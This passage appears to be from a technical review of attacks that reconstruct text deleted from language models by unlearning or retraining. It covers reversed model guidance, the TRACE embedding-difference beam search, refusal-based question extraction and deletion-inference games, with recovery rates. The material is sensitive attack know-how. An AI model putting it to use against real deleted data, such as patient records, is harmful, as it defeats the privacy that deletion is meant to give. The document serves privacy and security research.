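An attacker who used either model alone would choose "asthma", the most common condition in notes of this kind. Training on the removed note raised the probability of "diabetes" from 0.30 to 0.40, but "asthma" remained more likely. Combining the two models' probabilities gives extra weight to that rise, which puts "diabetes" first.

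In this example, any *w* above about 1.3 gives the right answer. At 1.4, "diabetes" ranks first by 0.44 to 0.43, and at 1.2, "asthma" still ranks first.

### Filtering out implausible words

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all have tiny probabilities at any given point in a text. The ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous even when the difference between them is meaningless. Suppose the original model gives "harbour" one chance in a million after "family history of", and the unlearned model gives it one chance in a trillion. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives 1, well above the 0.533 for "diabetes", so the attack would produce "family history of harbour".

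Wu and colleagues prevent this with a filter from contrastive decoding, a method of generating text by comparing two models. Before applying the formula, the attacker discards every token whose probability under the original model is less than a fraction γ (10<sup>−5</sup> by default) of that model's top probability. In the example, the top probability is 0.45, so the attacker keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 4.5 in a million, which excludes "harbour".

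They filter by the original model because it must have kept some trace of the removed text, since otherwise there would have been no need to unlearn it. The right word should therefore be at least plausible under that model. If γ were 1, only the original model's most probable word would pass the filter, and the attacker would gain nothing from the unlearned model.

### Recovery after exact unlearning

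Wu and colleagues tested the attack on Phi-1.5 and the larger Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 for three passes over each dataset and Llama2-7B for two, aiming for moderate memorisation. They then removed 10 per cent of the data by exact unlearning.

For MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology papers, the attacker had the first half of each removed text. For TOFU, the attacker was given the question and had to produce the answer. The TOFU forget set was a random tenth of the question-and-answer pairs, whereas the standard one contains every pair about certain authors. The unlearned model's training data therefore usually still included other questions about the same person.

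The table gives the exact-recovery rates in per cent. In each case the program always took the highest-ranked next token.

| Dataset | Model | Unlearned model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
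| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The attacker did better with both models than with the original alone in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues repeated the unlearning three times and report a standard deviation below one percentage point, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gains. The attacker therefore gained information from the retrained model, which supports their claim that exact unlearning can increase leakage when someone has kept the old model.

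Even in its best case, Llama2-7B on MUSE, the attack completed fewer than half of the passages exactly. The original model alone could probably have completed most of those.

Exact recovery improved proportionally more than average text overlap. On WMDP with Phi-1.5, exact recovery nearly tripled, while average ROUGE-L recall rose from 0.43 to 0.57. This is partly because one wrong word spoils an exact match and can lead to more errors after it. If an attack gets each word right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete a 20-word passage about 12 per cent of the time. Raising the accuracy for each word to 93 per cent nearly doubles that rate, to 23 per cent. A second model can therefore greatly improve exact recovery even if it only helps choose between a few words with similar probabilities, such as "asthma" and "diabetes".

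Wu and colleagues tested whether a better attack on the original model alone could match guidance. They used ETHICIST, an existing method that trains a prompt to draw memorised text out of a single model, and trained it on half of TOFU's retain set, which was more data than their own attacker had. On Phi-1.5, ETHICIST recovered 7.3 per cent of the removed answers exactly, compared with 7.0 per cent for ordinary prompting and 12.0 per cent for guidance. Combining ETHICIST with guidance raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the unlearned model provides information that is hard to get from the original alone. However, the test covers only one dataset and one small model, and an attacker could also have drawn many continuations from the original model instead of just one.

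The gain also held with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes much less compute because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. With LoRA on TOFU, exact recovery rose from 5.5 to 10.8 per cent on Phi-1.5. It rose from 1.8 to 5.5 per cent on Mixtral-8x7B, a much larger model that uses only part of its weights for each token. Wu and colleagues also tried the attack after approximate unlearning, but the gain was much smaller.

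All these results depend on a long prefix. *TRACE* tested the same attack on 512-token biology texts, giving it only the first ten words of each, and the attack's average recall on Llama2-7B was less than half that of the method *TRACE* proposes. That test used approximate unlearning, so the short prefix only partly explains the low recall. But an attacker who starts with ten words has to predict hundreds of tokens, and after the first wrong token both models are continuing a text that was never in the forget set.

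### Patient records

Half of a news article is a lot for an attacker to know in advance, and someone who has that much could perhaps look up the rest. A patient's name and date of birth are easier to obtain, so Wu and colleagues built a medical test in which the attacker knows only a few such details and tries to recover the contents of the record.

Wu and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 records of invented patients as SOAP notes, which doctors use to record a patient's complaints, the examination, the likely diagnosis and the plan. One record describes a twelve-year-old boy with recurring stomach pain and includes advice for his parents to keep a diary of his pain and stools. They replaced duplicate names so that each patient had a unique name. They then fine-tuned a model on the records and removed 100 of them by exact unlearning.

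The unlearned model alone completed none of the removed records exactly, the original model alone completed 14 per cent, and the two models together completed 21 per cent. Average recall rose from 0.32 with the original model alone to 0.46 with both.

The attacker's knowledge is more realistic in this test than in the others, but the test is small, and the gain is seven records. Because the records were long and highly structured, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for 11 passes, several times as many as in the other experiments. If a hospital trained its model less, there would probably be less to recover. Real notes are also messier than these records, which one language model generated from one template, so they could be harder to complete.

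### What changes the recovery rate

Wu and colleagues varied the settings of the attack on MUSE. The best guidance scale *w* was 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B, which had memorised much more of the removed news text and so needed less extrapolation. The best *w* also fell as they trained the original model for longer. The derivation predicts the direction of both effects, although its geometric mixture may be a simplification.

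The filter helped most at moderate settings, with γ between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>. Stricter settings made the results worse because the filter began to discard words that the comparison would have moved up.

The size of the forget set made little difference, whereas gradient matching did much worse as soon as Du and colleagues removed a second comment. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is largely specific to each text. The prefix probably helps too, because the opening of one patient's record mostly brings out what the model learned from that record, while the weight difference mixes all the removed records together. Handling many deletion requests at once therefore gives a developer little protection from this attack.

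### Choosing w without the answers

Wu and colleagues found the best *w* by comparing the attack's output with the true text, which a real attacker does not have. The MUSE results may therefore be slightly too favourable. The TOFU and WMDP results are more convincing in this respect, because Wu and colleagues reused the same two values and the attack still beat the baseline. An attacker could similarly use a published value for the same type of model.

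This would not always give the best result. Llama2-7B had memorised much less of WMDP than of MUSE, judging by how much the original model could complete alone. The derivation implies that it needed a larger *w* on WMDP, but the test kept the 1.4 that suited MUSE, and the gain was the smallest of the six. A larger value might have recovered more. In the medical test, *w* may have been too large. The printed examples use 2, the default for Phi-1.5, although 11 passes of training should have called for a smaller value. The LoRA experiment used 1.6 and the Mixtral experiment used 2, so one value does not suit every case.

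A more careful attacker could rehearse the attack by fine-tuning the same public pretrained model on similar text, then removing part of that text and retraining. The attacker knows which text was removed from this copy and can look for the *w* that recovers the most of it. Security researchers call such copies shadow models. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses them against image classifiers, to infer from the models before and after unlearning whether a given picture was in the retained data. The attack worked best when the shadow model and the target had both been retrained, but it still worked when the attacker did not know the target's unlearning method. That is encouraging for an attacker, although identifying a retained picture is a different task from completing a text. The shadow model would also have to memorise its data as thoroughly as the real model did, since the best *w*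 depends on that.

An attacker who has a few of the removed texts in full could skip the rehearsal and tune *w* on those. A former patient who asked a hospital to delete their record would have one such text, and a newspaper that demanded the removal of its articles would have many. An attacker with none could run the attack at several values of *w*, but would then have to choose from a short list of possible continuations for each prefix.

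## Can forgotten text be found without knowing any of it?

Reversed model guidance requires the attacker to know how each removed text begins. Someone who only sees that a developer has published an updated model would not know this, and might not even know whether the removed texts were medical records or newspaper articles. *TRACE* describes an attack that requires no part of any removed text. The attacker has white-box access to both the original and updated models and tries to reconstruct whole texts, including their openings.

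*TRACE* claims that no earlier method recovered removed texts from large language models without a prefix. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had tried this on small models with limited success, using a search that chose from the whole vocabulary at every step. The *TRACE* attack first uses the weights to shorten the list of possible words, then builds sentences.

### A word list from the embedding table

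A language model keeps its embeddings in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. To read a text, it looks up the row for each token and passes these rows to the next layer. If *h*<sub>i</sub> is the row the model looked up at position *i*, the gradient of the loss *L* for the row of token *v* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_v}=\sum_{i:\,x_i=v}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

The sum runs only over the positions where *v* occurs. If *v* does not occur in the text, the gradient is zero and the training step does not change its row. This holds for any number of steps, so a developer who unlearns eight texts by gradient ascent changes only the rows of the tokens in those texts.

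The attacker subtracts one embedding table from the other and keeps as candidates all tokens whose rows changed at all. In one test, the researchers used gradient ascent to make TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, unlearn sentences from MUSE. The candidates were exactly the tokens in those sentences.

Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, had already used this effect in FILM, the attack that performed poorly in the earlier comparison. They read the word list from the gradients that a participant in federated learning sends to the server. Those gradients are no longer available in the setting of *TRACE*, which uses the difference between two finished models instead.

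The list does not show how often a word occurs, where it appears or which of the removed texts it comes from. If eight short texts contain 250 different tokens between them, those tokens can form about 10<sup>48</sup> sequences of 20 tokens. That is far fewer than the 10<sup>90</sup> possible with a vocabulary of 32,000, but still too many to try. Some older models have a table with one row for each position in the text. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the gradients of such a table can reveal the full sequence when a batch holds only one text. The models tested in *TRACE* encode positions with a fixed formula instead, so the attacker has to work out the order another way.

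Methods such as gradient difference also train on retained texts, which adds the tokens of those texts to the list. Weight decay, a common training setting, can also lengthen the list because it shrinks all weights slightly at each step. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models rarely saw in training, notes that it affects even the rows of tokens that are absent from the input. An attacker would then have to look for rows that changed by more than this shrinkage. Adding noise or training further on other texts would lengthen the list too. Retraining removes most of the list's value, because the two models then come from separate training runs.

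### Models that share one table

At its output, a language model uses a table to turn its internal state into a probability for every token. Many small models save memory by reusing the embedding table for this, which is called tying the embeddings. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models in the experiments, as tied.

The simple test doesn't work when the input and output embeddings are tied, because every row then takes part in every prediction. The gradient for a row used as an output has the same form as in logistic regression, (*p* − *y*) times a vector, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token and *y* is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. A token that never appears in the text still gets a tiny probability, so its row moves a little at each step.

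The row of an irrelevant token usually moves much less than the row of a token that belongs in the text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.7, the factor is −0.3. For an irrelevant token with a probability of one in a million, the factor is 0.000001. An optimiser such as Adam can narrow this gap by making the updates more equal in size, but the researchers report that the removed tokens still changed significantly more than unrelated ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, they therefore took the 6,000 tokens with the largest changes.

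At least four-fifths of this list must be irrelevant, because the search for TOFU texts stops at 150 tokens and eight texts of that length contain at most 1,200 different tokens. The list still narrows the search to about 4 per cent of the model's vocabulary, which *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives as 151,936 tokens. The same paper shows that the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while those with 7 or 8 billion do not, so the complication mainly concerns small models, at least in these two families.

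### Scoring a sentence under both models

The attacker builds texts one token at a time with a beam search. The search starts from tokens on the list that could open a sentence, meaning those that begin with a capital letter or with an opening quotation mark or bracket, and extends each sequence only with tokens from the list. It can't start at the beginning of a text that opens with a lower-case word or a date in figures, although it might still pick up the text from a later word.

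The score compares the perplexity of the whole sequence under the two models. *TRACE* calls it the contrastive fluency score:

$$\mathrm{CFS}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}(x)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}}(x)^{A}},\qquad A=\alpha+\beta\ln|x|$$

The numerator is the perplexity gap, which measures how much less likely unlearning has made the sequence. The denominator penalises sequences to which the original model already assigned low probability. The exponent *A* sets the severity of this penalty and grows with the number of tokens |*x*|, and the attacker chooses α and β.

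With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a sequence of ten tokens has an exponent of 2 + 0.5 ln 10, or about 3.15. The table applies the score to four ten-token sequences with invented perplexities. The forgotten text's perplexity of 20 after unlearning is realistic, since the removed MUSE sentences averaged between 16 and 20 in two of the experiments.

| Ten-token sequence | Original model | Unlearned model | Gap | Score |
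|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten text | 3 | 20 | 17 | 0.53 |
| Retained text | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary sentence from neither set | 15 | 18 | 3 | 0.0006 |
| Gibberish | 500 | 900 | 400 | 0.000001 |

The forgotten text scores highest, by a factor of more than 20. An attacker who ranked the sequences by the gap alone would choose the gibberish, because its perplexity is so high under both models that even a meaningless difference between them is large. The filter in reversed model guidance solves the same problem. Ranking the sequences by the original model's perplexity alone would lead the attacker to choose the retained text, which that model has memorised slightly better than the forgotten text.

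### Why the exponent grows

Two words are often not enough for a model to recognise a text it has memorised. The researchers found that the openings of removed texts had high perplexity even under the original model, and that perplexity fell and then levelled off as the text continued. Penalising high perplexity severely at the start would therefore discard many correct openings. A sequence that is still unlikely under the original model later on is probably wrong, so a severe penalty does less harm there.

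Correct openings also vary widely in perplexity and in how much unlearning raises it. One removed text might begin with a rare surname and, after two tokens, have a perplexity of 200 under the original model and 2,000 under the unlearned one. Another might begin with common words and have perplexities of 30 and 33. The rare opening scores about seven times as high as the common one with α = 2, but the common one scores about 280 times as high with α = 6.

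The attack therefore ranks every set of candidates twice, once with α = 2 and once with α = 6, and keeps the best from both rankings. Setting both values to 2 made recovery worse, but the larger value worked well anywhere from 3 to 8. Letting the exponent grow with length also made the attack less sensitive to the smaller value. The researchers used the same settings for TOFU, MUSE and RWKU, and slightly milder ones for the long texts of WMDP, so the score seems to need little adjustment for different kinds of text.

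### Finding several texts at once

A beam search tends to fill up with variants of whichever text scores best. If one removed sentence begins "Being in default renders Kemble Water" and another "She thinks it is alarming", a small early difference in score can push every version of the second off the list. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the first words into groups and searching each group separately. They also started with as many phrases as there were words in the vocabulary and halved that number at each step, which is practical for phrases of four or five words but not for whole texts.

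*TRACE* splits the search into two stages, the first of which looks for varied openings. The attacker chooses a number *N*, roughly the number of texts they hope to find, and keeps several times that many sequences from each ranking. In the main experiments, the developer removed eight texts and *N* was 12. For most models, the search kept the best 60 sequences from each ranking, for a total of up to 120.

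After each step, the program groups the remaining sequences by similarity of wording, measured by ROUGE-L recall. The early steps produce many groups because most short openings have little in common. As the sequences grow, wrong ones drop out and the rest have more words in common. The first stage ends when at most *N* groups remain.

The second stage completes the openings with a much narrower search, which keeps only the best ten sequences in each ranking. A text counts as finished when the model produces its end-of-text token, when perplexity keeps rising after a full stop, or when the text reaches a maximum length. The program then removes every opening that the finished text covers and searches again from the rest until none remain.

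The similarity threshold matters when the removed texts resemble each other. Many TOFU entries ask the same question about different authors. If the threshold is too low, the program treats two such entries as one and never completes the second. The researchers used 0.7 for TOFU and 0.6 elsewhere, but report that 0.6 gives strong results on both kinds of text.

A real attacker would not know how many texts the developer had removed, so setting *N* to one and a half times the true number is somewhat generous to the attacker. The researchers also tried values of 8, 10, 12 and 14 for eight removed news sentences, and exact recovery on Llama2-7B stayed between 92.5 and 95 per cent, so an attacker who is slightly wrong about the number loses little. The test does not cover an attacker who looks for a dozen texts when the developer has removed hundreds.

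### How much the attack recovers

The main experiments cover six approximate unlearning methods. Four are gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL-regularised unlearning and negative preference optimisation (NPO). The other two add the retain-set term from gradient difference or KL-regularised unlearning to NPO. The researchers used six open models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, five on TOFU and five on MUSE. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over the data, then unlearned eight randomly chosen texts for two to six passes. They kept the version whose perplexities were closest to those of a retrained model, so the results do not depend on excessive unlearning.

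They repeated this for ten batches, or 80 texts in all. The baseline is the perplexity-only ranking that outperformed FILM, with the same word list and two-stage search as the full attack. The table gives exact-recovery rates on TOFU in per cent.

| Model | Gradient ascent: full score | Gradient ascent: original perplexity only | Gradient difference: full score | Gradient difference: original perplexity only |
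|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 78.75 | 10.0 | 71.25 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.5 | 0.0 | 68.75 | 0.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 95.0 | 28.75 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0 | 47.5 | 92.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 93.75 | 33.75 | 92.5 | 10.0 |

On Llama2-7B the attack recovered 76 of the 80 texts exactly after gradient ascent, compared with 23 for the baseline. After gradient difference it recovered 74, compared with 6. Across all six unlearning methods, its exact-recovery rate on this model was between 90 and 96.25 per cent. On MUSE, the rates for Llama2-7B were 93.75 per cent after gradient ascent and 92.5 per cent after gradient difference.

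Comparing the two models improved recovery substantially even in the weakest cases. On TOFU, the weakest result was for Mistral-7B after KL-regularised unlearning, where exact recovery was 61.25 per cent with the attack and 37.5 per cent with the baseline. On MUSE, the smallest gain was for StableLM-3B after gradient difference, where recovery rose from 32.5 to 62.5 per cent.

The researchers conclude that larger models are more vulnerable because they memorise more. The results support this when models with 1 to 3 billion parameters are compared with those with 7 billion. But Llama2-13B is about as vulnerable as Llama2-7B, perhaps because the results for both are already close to the maximum.

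These rates are high for an attacker who starts with no text, and higher than those of reversed model guidance, which is given half of each text. However, the scoring is more lenient and ignores false reconstructions. The developer also used approximate unlearning instead of retraining, and had trained the original model for longer, which generally makes its data easier to recover.

In one printed batch, the attack recovered word for word most of the 32 MUSE sentences that NPO had removed from Llama2-7B. One names a seventeen-year-old who had pleaded guilty to murder, and another reports a footballer's transfer fee. The attack failed completely on the longest text, a passage about the Commonwealth Games. Its closest output was a statement about a political party's finances, with figures that do not appear in the passage.

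### What the baseline leaves out

The gap between 28.75 and 95 per cent reflects only part of the value of having the unlearned model, because the baseline also used that model to make its word list. An attacker with only the original model would have no such list to separate the removed texts from everything else the model has memorised, and would probably recover fewer of them than this baseline does with the same kind of search.

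After gradient ascent, the list contains only words from the removed texts. Most retained texts need at least one word that is not on the list, so the search cannot produce them, and this restriction accounts for much of the baseline's success. When the developer also trains on retained texts, their words join the list and the search can produce them too. The original model has memorised both kinds of text, so its perplexity does not distinguish removed texts from retained ones, and much of the baseline's output consists of texts that were never removed.

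The baseline's scores on Llama2-7B support this explanation. They are identical for gradient ascent and NPO, which train only on the forget set, and lower but identical to one another for the four methods that also use retained texts. The baseline takes only the list from the unlearned model, so its scores should be equal within each group if the lists are the same.

On Qwen2.5-3B, the baseline recovered no text exactly under any of the six methods, while the full attack recovered at least 65 per cent. With tied embeddings and 6,000 candidates, the list excludes too little to be useful by itself, so most of the attack's success on this model must come from the score.

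### Larger forget sets

The recovery rate falls slowly as the developer removes more texts. On TOFU with Llama2-7B after gradient ascent, the attack exactly recovered 95.0 per cent of the texts when 8 were removed, 92.5 per cent when 16 were removed, 88.75 per cent with 32 and 71.1 per cent with 128. On MUSE, the rate with 128 texts was 74.2 per cent. TULA-DR, by contrast, did much worse as soon as the developer removed a second text.

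Gradient matching has to separate updates that have been added together, but for *TRACE* another removed text only adds some words to the list. The program computes each text's perplexity gap separately by running that text through the two models.

Part of the decline occurs because the search keeps only a limited number of sequences, while removing more texts gives it more words and openings to choose from. When the researchers tripled the number of sequences kept in the first stage, exact recovery of 32 MUSE sentences removed by NPO rose from 86.6 to 92.8 per cent. The narrower search had missed these additional texts because it dropped their openings. An attacker with more computing power could probably also improve on the result for 128 texts.

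That is the largest forget set in the study, but it is far smaller than what a publisher might ask a developer to remove. As the forget set grows, the word list will approach the vocabulary of ordinary English, and the attacker will lose the advantage of a short list.

### Comparison with reversed model guidance

Guidance did poorly on WMDP's long biology texts when it had only the first ten words of each. In the same test, the attack in *TRACE* received no prefix, yet its average recall was higher than guidance's for every model and unlearning method the researchers tried.

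In one example, the removed passage describes monkeypox. The text generated with guidance followed the passage for two sentences and most of a third, up to a remark that the illness can be severe. The original then says the illness can also be deadly, but the generated text said it often requires hospital treatment, then moved on to antiviral drugs and a compound from a parasitic flatworm. The attack in *TRACE* reproduced most of the passage almost word for word, but it skipped one sentence about immune deficiency and, near the end, began to repeat an earlier sentence about smallpox vaccination.

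This comparison favours the newer attack in one respect. Guidance, as Wu and colleagues designed it, follows a single continuation and cannot undo an error, while *TRACE* keeps dozens of alternatives and can drop a sequence that goes wrong. Combining the guidance formula with a beam search of the same width would show how much of the advantage comes from the score and how much from the wider search.

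The test on RWKU removed the difference in prior knowledge by giving all the methods the same prefixes of two to ten words, some only a name followed by "was" or "began". Each forget set consisted of descriptions of one public figure, averaging about 150 words each, and the researchers removed 16 at a time by gradient ascent. *TRACE* again did better than guidance at every prefix length. When all the descriptions begin with the same name, a two-word prefix does little to identify which one is meant, so guidance could follow only one continuation where several were correct.

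### Computing cost

Ordinary text generation runs the model once for each new token. The first stage of this attack keeps up to 120 sequences at each step and runs each one through both models, so adding a token takes up to 240 model runs. Each run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the program can compute the perplexity of every extension by adding one number to a running total. With 250 tokens on the list, it then has up to 30,000 extensions to rank.

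For sentences of 30 tokens, the first stage needs at most about 7,200 runs, and completing a dozen texts takes perhaps twice as many. This is comparable to generating a few tens of thousands of tokens normally, which someone with a single suitable graphics processor could easily do. The researchers used a server with eight, but they also had to train all the models and carry out the unlearning themselves.

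The amount of computation rises with the number of texts and the length of the list. With 128 removed texts, the first stage keeps up to 1,920 sequences. For Qwen2.5-3B, it keeps up to 240 and ranks 1.44 million extensions at each step. The researchers regard the extra computation as acceptable because an attacker with saved copies of both models can work offline and has no deadline.

### When the attacker cannot see the weights

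An attacker who can see only next-token probabilities can still compute the score, but cannot compare the embedding tables, so the search has to consider the full vocabulary at every step. The researchers tested this version on TinyLlama after using NPO to unlearn eight MUSE sentences at a time. When the original model had been trained for five passes, the attack recovered 55.0 per cent of the sentences exactly, compared with 76.25 per cent with white-box access. Average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.60. Both rates were lower after four passes of training and higher after six.

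The word list therefore helps a lot but is not essential. Without it, many more wrong openings compete for the same places in the first stage, so more of the correct ones drop out. TinyLlama has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the program must rank up to 3.84 million extensions at each step. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for models with larger vocabularies, such as Qwen2.5-3B, which has nearly five times as many tokens.

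This attacker also has to query both versions of the model with every surviving sequence. Recovering a few sentences would take thousands of queries, and each must return a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Few providers are likely to offer this to the public, and the number of queries could attract attention. The attack is more realistic for a business partner or an auditor with generous access.

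Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, consider an attacker with much less access but more prior knowledge. This attacker sees only the unlearned model's text output and has no original model to compare it with, but has a collection of questions from the retain set. The attack works on unlearning methods that make the model refuse questions about the forgotten subject.

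The attacker turns the known questions into templates by removing the names, so a question about one author's birthplace becomes "Where was {ENT1} born?". A program then puts other names into the templates and looks for questions that the model refuses to answer. Trying every combination would take too many queries, so the program keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is, and uses most of its queries on the promising combinations. Once it has found the name, it puts it into every template and ranks the resulting questions by how clearly the model refuses them.

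Au and colleagues report that the attack always identified the forgotten person or pair and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the forgotten questions. It does not recover the answers, and it works only if the forgotten name appears somewhere in the retained questions, because it takes its list of names from them. A refusal can still reveal private information. If a medical assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the attacker learns of a connection that the deletion was meant to hide.

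## Is retraining safer than approximate unlearning?

Retraining is safer if the attacker has only the new model. Du and colleagues tested this with comments they had deliberately mislabelled, since a classifier is unlikely to predict a wrong label unless it has trained on it. They trained OPT-1.3b on some of these comments, made it unlearn them, and tried to tell them apart from mislabelled comments it had never seen. When the model unlearned by gradient ascent, they identified 17 per cent of the removed comments while wrongly flagging only one unseen comment in a thousand. Of the five methods they tested, only retraining erased the comments thoroughly.

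It is less clear whether retraining is safer when the attacker also has the original model. Reversed model guidance gains most after retraining, while the attack in *TRACE* does far worse. Whether retraining is safer against a third attack, which only tries to identify removed texts, depends on how the attacker scores the texts.

### Why a perfect deletion can reveal data

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, give a simple example of a model that reveals the sum of its training examples. The sum of many examples reveals little about any one of them. But if the developer deletes one example and retrains, an attacker can subtract the new sum from the old one to recover the deleted example exactly. This works even though the deletion is flawless, because the new model is the one the developer would have had without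 ever training on that example.

The same effect occurs in linear regression, a real learning method. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to four points, written as (input, output), at (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 5). The least-squares line is 1.2 + 1.6*t*, where *t* is the input. The developer then deletes the fourth point and refits, which gives 1 + *t*. Of the two weights, the intercept has changed by 0.2 and the slope by 0.6.

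If the developer had taken a single step of gradient ascent, the ratio of these two changes would have been the deleted input. Here the ratio is 3, but the deleted input was 2. Retraining also lets the line settle into its best position for the remaining points, which distorts the change. The exact relation is

$$A\,(\theta_{\text{original}}-\theta_{\text{unlearned}})=(y-\hat{y})\,x$$

where *x* is the deleted input with a 1 in front for the intercept, *y* is its output and *ŷ* is the original model's prediction for it. The matrix *A* is the sum of *xx*<sup>T</sup> over the remaining points. In this example it multiplies the first change by 3 and the second by 2, which gives (0.6, 1.2), or 0.6 times (1, 2). The deleted input was therefore 2. The original line predicted 4.4 there and was 0.6 too low, so the deleted output was 5.

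An attacker would not know *A* but could estimate it from public data of the same kind, since *A* depends only on the distribution and number of inputs. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning: Simple Models Are Vulnerable* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that reconstruction can work against exactly retrained linear models.

The calculation works because a set of points normally has only one best-fitting line, so the whole change in the line comes from the deletion. A neural network's weights also depend on random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, so the weight difference after retraining reflects both the deletion and those random choices.

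### Guessing which example the developer deleted

Gao and colleagues define two attacks as games, in the style of cryptography. Both assume that the developer retrains perfectly and that the attacker can query the models but not see their weights.

In deletion inference, a referee picks two training examples at random and shows them to the attacker, who can then query the original model. The referee tosses a coin to decide which example to delete, then retrains the model without it. The attacker queries the new model and guesses which example was deleted. Random guessing succeeds half the time, so a system is insecure to the extent that some practical attacker does better. The attacker is allowed to know that a deletion took place. Gao and colleagues compare this to a document with blacked-out passages, where readers can see that something is missing.

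Their attack compares how much the loss on each example changed and picks the one whose loss rose more. They prove a result that supports this choice for any training method that finds the lowest possible total loss. If *e* is the deleted example and the sum runs over all the others, then

$$\ell_{\text{unlearned}}(e)-\ell_{\text{original}}(e)\;\ge\;\sum_{e'\neq e}\big[\ell_{\text{original}}(e')-\ell_{\text{unlearned}}(e')\big]\;\ge\;0$$

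The sum can't be negative, because the retrained model has the lowest possible loss on the remaining examples. The original model has the lowest possible loss on all the examples together, so retraining must raise the loss on *e* by at least as much as it lowers the total loss on the others. In the straight-line example, the squared error on the deleted point rises from 0.36 to 4, while the total error on the other three falls from 0.84 to 0.

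A perfect deletion therefore cannot lower the loss on the deleted example, and usually raises it. The result covers only the combined loss on the other examples, so the loss on any one of them may still rise. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which large networks don't do.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on small datasets, retraining in full each time. It guessed correctly 99.8 per cent of the time for linear regression on both regression datasets, but only 80 and 72 per cent of the time for small neural networks. For neural network classifiers, the rate ranged from 54 to 93 per cent. The attack also worked in most cases on larger image classifiers trained on 15,000 to 30,000 pictures, even when the researchers removed 100 pictures at once.

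*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar attack on classifiers. The attacker trains pairs of models on similar data and removes an example from one model in each pair, then trains another classifier on the pairs' outputs to recognise the signs of a deletion. According to Gao and colleagues, the attack worked much better than ordinary membership inference on the original model alone. Chen and colleagues could stop it by publishing only the predicted label, without probabilities. Gao and colleagues object that this does not rule out other attacks.

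### Reconstructing an example after retraining

In the second game, deletion reconstruction, the attacker gets no candidates and has to produce a guess within a chosen distance of the deleted example. An attacker who can do this can usually win the first game too, by choosing the candidate closer to the reconstruction. This fails only if the two candidates are so alike that the reconstruction could match either. If reconstruction works 90 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of pairs are too similar, the attacker wins the first game at least 85 per cent of the time.

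Gao and colleagues reconstructed handwritten characters from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training pictures and gives each new picture the label of the most similar one. The labels were the characters' languages. The attacker sends many other characters to the models from before and after the deletion, and keeps those whose predicted language has changed. The deleted picture must have been their nearest neighbour, so they tend to look like it. The attacker then sets each pixel to black or white by majority vote among them.

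An attack that compared the models before and after deletion reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted characters, and the classifier assigned 35 of those 40 to the right language. A similar attack on the original model alone produced only one picture that the classifier assigned correctly. Each language had many stored characters, so a majority vote over everything with the same label gave a meaningless blur. In this experiment, nearly all the recovered information came from having the second model.

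Gao and colleagues also attacked simple language models that predict each word from the one or two words before it. These models only count how often words occur together, so deleting a sentence and retraining changes only the counts for that sentence. The attacker lists all word pairs that have become less likely and looks for a chain that uses each of them once. They report that this can recover the deleted sentence completely. Large language models learn by gradient descent instead of counting, so many probabilities change for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

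### Guidance gains little from a damaged model

Wu and colleagues compared retraining with six approximate methods, using each to remove the same 400 question-and-answer pairs, a tenth of TOFU, from Phi-1.5. The original model alone completed 7.0 per cent of the removed answers exactly. The table gives the exact-recovery rate when the attacker also had the unlearned model. It also gives the unlearned model's ROUGE-L recall on the retain set, which measures how well that model still worked.

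| Unlearning method | Recall on retain set | Exact recovery with both models (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.57 | 12.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 9.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.29 | 8.0 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 8.0 |
| KL-regularised unlearning | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| NPO with KL regularisation | 0.25 | 7.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 7.3 |

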